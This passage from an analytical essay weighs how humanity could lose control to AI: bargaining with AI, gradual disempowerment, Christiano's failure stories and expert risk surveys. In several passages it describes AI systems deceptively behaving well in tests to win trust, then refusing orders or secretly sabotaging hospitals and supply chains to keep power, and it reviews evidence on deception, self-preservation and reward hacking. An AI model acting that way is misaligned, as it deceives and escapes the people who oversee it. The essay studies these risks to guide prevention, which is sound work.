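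In the worked example, people would do better to wait if trade was worth more than 0.05 to them. Trade might also persuade the AI to accept a smaller share, because it would lose its customers in a war. But an AI that grew rich could also become stronger. If its wealth raised next year's p from 0.95 to 0.99, people could get only 0.11 by bargaining, and trade would have to be worth more than 0.09 to make up the difference. Salib and Goldstein recognise the danger that AI will use its rights to gain power, but they expect the incentives for peace to outweigh that danger where the rights make any difference.

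Their case also depends on people having something to sell. They argue that people could still have something to sell long after AI is better at every job. An AI that could earn $1,000 an hour designing medicines would still gain by paying a person $20 to do an hour's filing, even if it could do the filing faster. This works as long as AI labour is scarce. If the AI could run another copy of itself for an hour for less than $20, it would have no reason to hire the person, so whether peace lasts may depend more on the price of computing than on how intelligent AI becomes.

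Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably unnecessary, but Goldstein's paper on war suggests making AI systems citizens of democracies or founding a democratic AI state, because democracies rarely fight each other. That evidence comes from states where human voters suffer the harms of war. It may not apply to AI voters that could copy themselves, because they might have less to fear from war and could soon outvote everyone else.

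### Who would make the deal, and who would enforce it?

All of these models treat "AI" and "humanity" as two players. The commenter who compared conquest with buying paperclips thinks the real sides would be two rival coalitions, each including both people and AI systems. Salib and Goldstein reply that millions of copies of one system, with the same goals and able to coordinate, would in effect be one player, and that the first such system might crowd out investment in others. Crowding out seems doubtful while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have advanced models. Copies may also disagree, because, as Carlsmith points out, each might want power for itself, much as clones of a selfish person would not necessarily help one another.

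Goldstein answers that AI systems could wage a civil or guerrilla war without a government. That is true, but making peace would be harder without one, because an agreement with one group of systems would not bind the rest. A promise from an American company would likewise mean little if a foreign army could still attack the AI or the next Congress could repeal its rights. Divisions among humans might therefore give an AI allies in a war while leaving it without a reliable partner for a settlement.

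Courts could enforce small contracts as long as the state was stronger than the AI systems involved. For example, a court could freeze an AI company's accounts if the company didn't deliver a medicine it had sold. But a court couldn't enforce a contract against a system that no longer needed banks, customers or human police. Contracts with such a system would last only while both sides gained more from keeping them than from breaking them, which is why Salib and Goldstein put so much weight on future trade.

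They limit their argument to "moderately powerful" AI, which might beat people but would run a real risk in trying. Goldstein sets a similar limit and remarks that theories of war don't apply to people who step on anthills. In the model, if p is 0.999 and the AI would lose only 0.001 by going to war, people could get at most 0.002 of the prize. Peace would still be slightly better for the AI than war, but people would have almost nothing to bargain with. If Greenblatt is right that keeping everyone alive would take less than a billionth of the resources AI could eventually reach, 0.002 would be far more than enough. Whether people got it, though, would depend on what the AI wanted.

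## Can people lose control without anyone seizing it?

War and bargaining both need an opponent, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose power without one. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions can't run without human work and thought, so they do badly if they neglect people too much. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate the second reason because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on human work and thought.

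If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both reasons weaken. People would then lose influence gradually, without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI system trying to gain power.

### Three institutions that need people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly changed in over a century. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they earn wages for it, so they don't have to care about the people who drink it. Those people can buy it because they earn money through their own work.

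If AI does the work, people lose their wages and have less to spend, so businesses gain less by serving them. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work, but AI might leave them few mental tasks to move to. Firms that kept people in charge of investments and suppliers would lose business to firms that put AI in charge. Students and employers would also stop paying for training in skills they expected machines to acquire, so human workers would become less useful even before machines had those skills.

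Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Ideas and customs compete to spread, but those that ruined the communities that held them tended to die out with those communities, which limited how harmful a successful idea could be. This limit would disappear if AI systems could create ideas and pass them to one another. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into an emotional, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the posts and articles became training data. Other companies' models later behaved similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, though, and developers now adjust their products to prevent this behaviour, so people could still remove a pattern they disliked.

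Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states' need for taxes, soldiers and officials pushed rulers to share power. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less, and can keep power by paying off the army and the elite. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might behave similarly. If AI also ran its police and courts, there would be fewer people who could refuse an order, and the law might become too complicated for citizens to follow without help from AI.

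The connections between these institutions can spread damage as well as correct it. Voters might make the state rein in the economy, but companies can also use their profits to influence governments and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy can also move the problem from one institution to another. Suppose wages disappear and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could again buy what they need, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

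### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose human incomes double while the economy grows fortyfold, and the rest of the output goes into computers and calculations that no person asked for. People would be twice as rich, but their share of the economy's income would fall from 100% to 5%. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can make and share their art more easily than ever but have little influence over the states they live in.

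In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though the economy looks wealthy. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy, or suppliers might stop producing things that only people want.

The step from relative to absolute disempowerment needs more support than the first step. People with 5% of an enormous economy could easily buy food, so their share would have to keep falling, or somebody would have to take it from them. Greenblatt estimates that keeping everyone alive would take less than a billionth of the resources within AI's reach, but he was thinking of AI systems that could decide to spare people. In a competitive market nobody makes that decision, and a wheat field goes to whoever pays most for it, so keeping people alive would still require someone with the power to intervene.

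### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano described two related kinds of failure in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals people can measure quickly, but helps less with goals they can't. For example, a campaign can find out by trial and error how to make Bob vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants.

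The gap between a measurable target and what people want matters once AI systems pursuing such targets run important institutions. A police force can lower reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging people from reporting them, and a system that tries millions of strategies will find a way to discourage reporting if that works better. At first, people notice and improve the measure. Eventually the institutions become too complicated for anyone to repair this way, and the systems resist reforms that interfere with their targets. People may be getting richer the whole time, so they might never all agree that something has gone wrong.

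In the second story, some AI systems do seek power. They are deceptively aligned, behaving well in training and tests to earn trust. They would cooperate until society could no longer recover from many of them failing together. They might then stop cooperating during a war or a natural disaster, when one failure could set off others. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which generals find that the army's systems ignore an order and that every possible response depends on the same systems.

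Carl Shulman commented that these descriptions could mislead readers into thinking that no robot army ever takes over. Christiano agreed that he expected a robot takeover to follow fairly soon, perhaps after about a year. He had focused on the earlier period because it was the last time people could do anything. In a later interview on the AXRP podcast (2021), he compared handing work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. He said people couldn't easily reverse the decision, because the employees could stop them and almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose reversing it.

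Another reader questioned the sudden ending, because the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so might police one another. Similarly, the world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but they have no way to coordinate and little to gain. These incentives make a mass revolt less likely, but they don't restore human control. The systems would have no need to revolt if they expected to end up with nearly everything anyway.

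### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones, which is easy to confuse with the difference between Christiano's stories. A decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, such as an attack by a superintelligence. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

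Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, attackers use household devices to attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments respond to unrest with surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments add more. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave so little room for error that a modest shock could spread from one part of society to the next.

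In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society breaks down, whereas the institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment* may work better than ever for purposes that have little to do with people. Her distinction concerns how a catastrophe develops, so it leaves open who ends up with power. In Christiano's second story, dependence accumulates over a long time before a decisive end.

| Account | What removes human power | Must AI systems seek power? | Outcome |
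|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions need people less and less | No | Institutions flourish without serving people |
| Christiano, first story | AI pursues whatever is easy to measure | No | People can no longer steer society |
| Christiano, second story | AI systems earn trust, then stop obeying | Yes | AI systems are in control |
| Kasirzadeh, accumulative risk | Many smaller harms weaken society | No | Civilisation collapses |

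Both of Christiano's stories assume that people have failed to build AI that tries to do what its users intend. Kulveit and colleagues go further and argue that solving this problem would not be enough, because each system could do what its owner asked while institutions as a whole gradually stopped serving human interests.

### Could people rely on good advice?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson objects that handing decisions to AI isn't necessarily a loss. People can be selfish, narrow-minded and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might govern better and even increase people's effective control over events. He also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appeared. A good adviser could warn a government that it was becoming independent of its citizens and suggest a remedy in time.

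Someone who takes advice keeps control only if they can reject it. A patient who always follows her doctor's advice can still change doctors, and she can usually tell whether she is getting better. A minister is in a weaker position if he asks an AI system which law to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means, especially when the results take ten years to appear. He could ask a second system, but two systems trained on similar data might make the same mistake. Over time, his department might also lose the staff who could have checked the answers.

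It also matters whom the adviser serves. A citizen with one cheap model might face a ministry that runs thousands of better ones. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, but they say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

Even a perfectly honest adviser can't remove a conflict between what is good for one country and what is good for all of them. Suppose ten countries are considering replacing their senior officials with AI, and each country that does so gains 3 units of benefit but adds competitive pressure that takes 1 unit from every country, including itself. Each country gains a net 2 by automating, whatever the others do, so each adviser recommends it. If all ten follow the advice, each gains 3 but loses 10. The advisers should also explain that a treaty would leave everyone better off, and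 they might be very good at negotiating one. But governments have had clear scientific warnings about climate change for decades and have still done less than the warnings called for.

### Do ownership and votes preserve influence?

If people own the companies that use AI, they don't need wages. They could hold shares, let AI systems invest for them, and spend the profits as they liked. Businesses would still have a reason to serve them.

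Whether this works over the long run depends on how fast human wealth grows compared with wealth that no person effectively controls. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that some AI systems might in effect own themselves. Suppose people start with 95% of all wealth and such systems with 5%. If human wealth falls behind by 2% a year, perhaps because people spend more of their income, people still have 87% after 50 years. If it falls behind by 10% a year, they have 9%. Competition might prevent the larger gap, because AI systems that had to rent computers might earn barely enough to keep running. People could also tax them. A few with valuable inventions or powerful networks could still save and grow.

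Past owners have lost their position when the sources of wealth changed. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost ground to factory owners. Shareholders also need courts that will enforce their rights. A worker who loses his savings can earn more, but in an economy without jobs the same loss could leave him with nothing.

People can also keep formal control after losing real control. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, but he doesn't decide how the government spends them. This supports the idea that people might keep their titles and votes while losing control of decisions. But British kings didn't lose power through unnoticed drift. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed, and James II lost his throne to a rival who accepted limits. Later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what could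 happen if they refused.

Votes may count for more than the argument about labour suggests. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Norway has had a large oil income for half a century and is still a democracy. Neither case is a complete test, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway was democratic before it found oil and still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Both cases still suggest that strong institutions can last after one of the pressures that helped to create them has weakened. The danger of people losing control would be much greater in a country that automated its police before it had free elections.

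### Competition and resistance

A country could decide to keep people in charge and accept slower growth. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had given up the most control. Rules requiring human oversight would also be expensive, so companies would look for ways around them. The researchers therefore consider limits on AI's influence mostly temporary measures unless many countries adopt them together.

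Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts like this, each loss of influence causes the next and nobody organises to stop it. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules protecting them from AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies and public debate more tightly.

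Jedlička predicts that conflict over AI could produce a sudden break, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology reaches any comparable threshold. The conflict might be between people whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and people who have lost work or independence. This fills a gap in the gradual accounts, although Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest and revolution in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and expect AI-run surveillance and police to make both less effective. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' revolts often had only a short-lived direct effect.

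Which side is right may depend on timing. Strikes work while employers need workers. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI steadily takes over the remaining human tasks. Wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is how it happens, workers will have the most bargaining power while their wages are rising and they have little reason to use it. Resistance would have to come from people who expected the collapse even as their own pay went up. Voters sometimes act on forecasts, for example by supporting higher pension contributions, but seldom so early.

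Competitive pressure also has limits. Countries have to outcompete their rivals only in what keeps them safe and solvent, so a rich country could keep some human courts and councils even if they were inefficient. The pressure would be hardest to resist in weapons, finance and AI research, where a small delay could do serious harm.

### Attempts to model and measure the drift

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* turns the economic part of the argument into a flowchart in which AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, people lose paid work, and they can no longer afford to survive. Most of the remedies come late in the chain, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met. The flowchart fits absolute disempowerment better than relative disempowerment, because people living on a generous state income would avoid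 the last step but might still have no say in anything.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements but do not report any. For the economy, they would track AI's share of output separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely read or watched material people still create. For politics, they suggest measuring the complexity of legislation and AI's role in the courts and the police.

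These numbers would show how much people use AI, not how much influence they have lost. A council that let AI write all its bus timetables might serve passengers better and change any timetable the day they complained, while one that used AI only to decide who gets housing might be unable to explain or reverse those decisions. Researchers could test influence more directly by checking what happens when people want a different result. For example, they could record how often a new government's instructions change what its departments do, how long that takes, and whether departments that use more AI respond more slowly. Departments ignored ministers long before AI, so researchers would need figures from earlier decades for comparison.

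The academic literature may be a poor guide to how likely the drift is. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few covered infrastructure, the power of large technology companies or people's ability to respond. They searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared, but Jedlička's criticism suggests that people's ability to respond still gets too little attention.

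### Is it a takeover?

The case for calling gradual disempowerment a takeover rests on its result. If people permanently lose the ability to change how they are governed, they may not care whether an AI system planned it. Some versions also end with AI controlling every army, as Shulman pointed out. If the term excludes these cases, someone who hears that a takeover is unlikely may think that people will stay in charge, when they could still lose control gradually.

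The argument for reserving "takeover" for active seizure is that losing control without a seizure has different causes and remedies. Investigators can look for an AI system's hidden plans, and engineers can try to contain it. But there is no plan to find if people lose control because thousands of companies and ministries each made a sensible decision to automate. Preventing that would take taxes, treaties and laws about who may decide what. As Chin and colleagues argue, people can lose control without AI gaining it, and the policy term "passive loss of control" already covers many of these cases.

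Using "takeover" broadly, to include cases where nobody seizes control, would shift blame to AI for choices that executives, voters and customers had made, and that some of them had profited from. It would also combine the probability of a seizure with the probability of losing control without one, although the two depend on different evidence. Using the word only for seizures would obscure the fact that a society can lose the ability to recover even if nobody attacks it. It might also encourage governments to prepare only for an enemy.

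It seems better to keep the narrow meaning of "takeover", as long as anyone who estimates the chance of a takeover also estimates the chance of losing control without one. The difference is easiest to see when people try to take control back. Suppose that in 2050 a newly elected government orders the AI systems that run its ministries to hand their work back to people. If the systems obey, but hospitals and food deliveries fail within days and the government withdraws the order, people have lost control without anyone seizing it. If the systems refuse, or secretly cause the failures to make the government give in, the gradual loss of control has become a takeover.

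## Which routes deserve the most attention?

Separating takeover from other ways of losing control requires more than one probability. Paul Christiano published several in 2023 because people kept asking him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and his answer depended on what they meant.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that people build take over | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including by later systems that AI builds | 22% |
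| Most people die because of a takeover, within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Most people die for any reason in those 10 years | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future in those 10 years | 46% |

By "powerful" Christiano means good enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% combines 22% for takeover, 9% for mass death from other causes, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for other lasting mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. Quoted alone, the 11% might make him seem an optimist and the 46% a pessimist. He also says his numbers change from day to day and are precise to about half a significant figure.

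The importance of takeover also depends on which outcome someone cares about. In Christiano's estimates, takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points of risk of mass death and 22 of the 46 points of risk of a lastingly damaged future, so slightly more than half of the risk of lasting damage doesn't involve a takeover. Christiano also defines takeover somewhat differently from Bales, counting any world governed by AI systems that don't share our values or care much about helping us, even if they never seized power.

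His estimates assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. If nobody tried, he thought the 15% would be more like 50%. A low estimate of this kind is therefore a poor reason to stop working on prevention, since it is low partly because it assumes that work will continue.

### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It randomly assigned each person one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The first version covered future AI advances in general, the second added a limit of 100 years, and the third covered only cases where people couldn't control advanced AI. The median answer was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third.

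This can't be right, because failing to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Each person saw only one version of the question, so no individual was inconsistent, but the group rated extinction or disempowerment from this one cause as more likely than from AI advances in general. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The same effect could distort any comparison of routes, by making those with a well-known story look more likely than those without one.

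The result also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% for the general version. This is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high numbers.

Critics have suggested that people already worried about AI were more likely to take part in the survey. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5%. This answers the criticism well, but it doesn't show that AI researchers, or anyone else, can put reliable numbers on such questions. Grace herself treats the results as rough estimates.

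People's estimates can depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post from 2025, describes an earlier survey by the institute about human extinction by 2100. Respondents who had to give a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who had to answer in the form "1 in X", and saw the odds of some other events for comparison, gave a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Given an effect that large, a difference of a few percentage points between two routes means very little.

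### Multiplying the steps

One way to make an estimate easier to check is to split it into steps. In a 2021 draft of his report on power-seeking AI, Joseph Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand how power works (65%).
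2. People have strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying them gives

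0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The steps make it easier to see where two people disagree. Someone who expects alignment to be easy will object to the third premise, and someone who trusts governments to respond in time will object to the fifth. But small differences on several premises can change the result a lot. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 10 percentage points gives an overall probability of 12%, and lowering each by 10 points gives less than 2%.

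Many people think a product like this is too low because disaster could happen in other ways. Carlsmith's chain is about misaligned AI systems that seek power, so it leaves out coups by people and gradual disempowerment. *Will AI end everything*, a talk on making such guesses, also covers one scenario, in which bad AI agents control the future, and tells listeners to think about others before settling on an overall number. Four routes with a 5% chance each would add up to 20% if they never occurred together, but the total would still be 5% if they always did. The routes share causes such as fast progress and careless developers, so the total should lie somewhere in between.

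The objection also applies within the chain. Even if the third premise is false and aligned systems are fairly easy to build, a hurried company could still build a misaligned one. People also rarely give any step a probability above 90%, so a story split into ten steps will look unlikely however good it is. Ten steps at 80% each have a combined probability of 11%. Survival can be made to look unlikely in the same way. If it needs ten things to go right and each has a 90% chance, humanity survives only 35% of the time. Arguing about whether disaster or survival has more steps won't settle much, and it seems more useful to ask which steps different routes share.

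Carlsmith's method also gives little information about how AI systems would win, since its fifth premise covers war, hacking and persuasion alike. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that when a range is published instead of one number, readers tend to remember the lowest figure. The commenter's example was a 2017 summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe at 1 to 10%. According to the commenter, most specialists thought the risk was above 10%.

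### Surveys that compare the routes

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to be the cause. In the first, as in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two more came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*. In one of these, AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and in the other they seek influence and then turn on people together. The last two scenarios were a human war made worse by AI and deliberate misuse of AI.

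The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. Individuals disagreed much more than these similar medians suggest. Every scenario got at least 70% from somebody, and nearly two-thirds of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three options. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 for a random guess to 6 for complete certainty.

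Researchers answered the survey before ChatGPT existed, so the results are now mostly of historical interest. One finding that remains relevant is that the superintelligence scenario had received far more study than the others, although respondents didn't think it was more likely, and 69% had come to think it less likely since entering the field. Some of the "other scenarios" respondents described had never appeared in public. We can't infer from the survey whether force or intellect is the more likely route, because a hostile superintelligence could use either.

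*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, run in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, looking five years ahead. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Experts gave one set of estimates assuming the world carries on as it is and another assuming it takes practical, cost-effective precautions.

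| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Racing between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | about 17% | 9% |

These numbers are high for five years, partly because of the threshold. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would still leave every government in place. A risk can therefore rank high because it could easily cause a disaster of that size, even if it would hardly ever lead to a takeover. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion, hacking and weapons design, whether a criminal or a misaligned system uses them, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers only deliberate use by people.

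The second column may be more useful than the first. Experts expected precautions to cut the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from centralised power by only about two-fifths. Their comments suggest this is because the companies and governments best placed to limit concentrated power often gain from it. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may have interpreted "practical precautions" differently, so the gap could partly reflect those differences.

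For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in May and June 2026. It set a much higher threshold, asking about catastrophes in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a 10% chance if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

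The two surveys don't contradict each other, because they concern different death tolls. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, while Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths. But neither survey would properly measure a peaceful takeover. The comfortable AI government from the second section kills nobody, so the institute's question would not cover it at all, and the Delphi experts would have had to count it as some kind of intangible harm.

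### How good is the evidence about AI systems?

Survey respondents' opinions about a route should depend partly on whether AI systems have the abilities and tendencies it requires. Uuk and colleagues checked the quality of the evidence on whether AI systems have those required for active loss of control. They chose 19 influential studies of eight properties: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training), persuasion, reward hacking (getting rewards in ways the designer didn't intend), self-preservation, strategic deception, and situational awareness (a model's ability to recognise what it is and what situation it is in).

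Three of the researchers then rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the study measures what it is meant to measure. A test of deception lacks it, for example, if the model is only repeating a story it has read. Content validity is whether the study covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. A study that did badly on any one of these was rated "speculative", regardless of its results.

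They judged six of the eight properties, and loss of control overall, "weakly plausible". This phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and doesn't mean that loss of control is unlikely. No study had high external validity, because most put models in artificial situations, often with strong hints about what to do.

Deception had the broadest support, from several independent studies, and was the only property that stayed "weakly plausible" when the researchers scored everything more strictly. The evidence for replication was speculative, because one study found models could copy themselves and another found they fell short at some of the necessary steps. The researchers rated situational awareness "weakly implausible", though more generous scoring would reverse that rating. Models failed the tests in the most rigorous study, and models in other studies may have recognised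 test questions from their training data.

This is the best available check on one part of the problem, but we can't use it to rank the routes. The studies cover models released up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues leave out passive loss of control. The evidence for a route can also be poor for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the route is. For example, no responsible laboratory will let a capable model try to escape onto the open internet to see whether it succeeds. Uuk and colleagues therefore advise regulators not to expect the same standard of proof for loss of control as for risks with simpler causes.

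The Hugging Face break-in provides some of the missing realism, but little evidence about whether agents would try to keep power, which most of the argument is about.

### What a ranking should take into account

The usual rule in risk management is to multiply each harm's likelihood by its severity and put effort into the risks in proportion. Saeri and colleagues cite an international standard, ISO 31000, for this approach. It is a reasonable start, but it measures only the size of a problem, and someone deciding what to do next also needs to know how much difference their work would make. That depends on how much warning people will get, how many routes a single safeguard covers, and how many people are already working on the problem.

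Warning time can reverse a ranking, as an invented example shows. Suppose a foundation can pay for one of two five-year programmes. One would help prevent a takeover by robot armies, which has a 6% chance of happening. The other would help prevent a takeover by AI systems that have secretly got into the computers of banks, ministries and power companies, which has a 4% chance. The outcomes are equally bad, and each programme would halve the risk it addresses if it finished in time. Going by probability and severity, the foundation should choose the programme on robot armies, because it removes 3 percentage points of risk and the other removes 2.

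But robot armies need factories, and people would notice the factories eight years before it was too late to respond. The first clear sign of infiltration would come only two years before that point. The foundation could therefore wait for signs of a robot army and still finish in time, unless politicians ignored them, which there is a 20% chance they would do, but it would always finish too late if it waited for signs of infiltration.

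| | Robot armies | Secret infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody acts | 6% | 4% |
| Risk if the programme starts now | 3% | 2% |
| Risk if the programme waits for a warning | 3.6% | 4% |
| Benefit of starting now | 0.6 points | 2 points |

Infiltration is now the better choice by a wide margin. The ranking reverses again if the chance that people ignore the warning is above two-thirds. So the decision depends more on whether governments act on warnings than on the exact probabilities of the two takeovers. Pandemics, financial crises and climate change provide plenty of evidence about how governments respond to warnings.

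Warning time also depends on how fast AI improves. The optimists and pessimists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because policy and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a huge one happened. If progress is fast enough, people might have less than eight years' warning even of a robot army.

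A safeguard that works against several routes can be worth more than a better one that works against a single route. For example, if three routes have chances of 4%, 3% and 3%, cutting each by a fifth removes 2 percentage points of risk in total, while halving one of the 3% routes removes 1.5. Good security at AI companies works against several routes because it makes it harder for a model to copy itself out, for a foreign state to steal it, and for a plotter to give it a hidden loyalty. Uuk and colleagues make a similar point about tests of persuasion and replication, which are useful for judging misuse by people as well as loss of control.

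Neglect matters because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next thousand. But a problem may be neglected because nobody can think of anything useful to do about it. Neglect can also end within a few years. Hardly anyone had written about secretly loyal AI in 2020, but by 2026 several research groups were studying it.

### The case for each route

The best reason to put force first is that it is people's last resort. If a company, a dictator or an AI system gains too much influence by any other route, people can still take it back as long as soldiers and police answer to them. Once machines replace those soldiers and police, a mistake anywhere else may be permanent. On this view, the automation of armies deserves the most attention even if a robot war is one of the least likely ways for trouble to start. War would also probably kill more people than persuasion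 would. On the other hand, armies are cautious about replacing soldiers, rivals watch each other's weapons closely, and defence ministries already employ many people to work on this kind of threat.

The case for putting hacking and persuasion first is that an AI system needs no body for either, and both are already happening. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked what was most likely to cause the first major harm from AI, meaning at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the most common answers were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, ahead of military systems. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050. Hacking can also stay hidden, so it may give the least warning. But most AI-enabled hacking will be ordinary crime, and a rise in fraud losses is little evidence of whether an AI system could govern anyone. Ranking takeover routes by counting incidents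 would therefore confuse the problem of crime with the problem of takeover.

A seizure of power by people requires the fewest new assumptions, because many people throughout history have wanted to rule and AI systems wouldn't need to develop goals of their own. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, listed the misuse of AI to seize power as a separate danger, alongside AI systems acting for themselves, misuse for destruction, economic disruption and the indirect effects of rapid change. He didn't strictly rank these dangers, but he took the first two equally seriously.

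Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Democracies can decline without a coup or much help from AI, and "centralisation of power" in the Delphi study includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The case is strongest for the years before AI systems can take over by themselves, since a plotter could use systems that would be no danger on their own.

Gradual loss of control can happen without a plotter or a hostile system, and alignment research alone may not prevent it. It would also be harder to notice than a coup or a war, because each step towards depending on AI looks like progress. Preparing now would be worthwhile even if the worst effects were decades away, because workers and voters have more bargaining power while institutions still need them. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study were pessimistic about part of this problem, and thought inequality and unemployment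 had an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with precautions.

The main argument against putting gradual loss first is that a slow process gives people many chances to change course, and they have corrected slow problems before. It is also unclear what a dedicated effort against gradual loss would do next year, whereas an AI company can hire a security team tomorrow. If AI progress is rapid, a sudden takeover could also make the slower danger irrelevant.

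The case for focusing on preventing hacking and persuasion seems the strongest of the four for the next few years, provided that the work concentrates on security and monitoring that would also help against coups and misaligned AI. This judgement depends heavily on how much warning there would be. Someone who expects governments to ignore the automation of armies until it is complete should rank force higher.

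### Does all this draw attention away from present harms?

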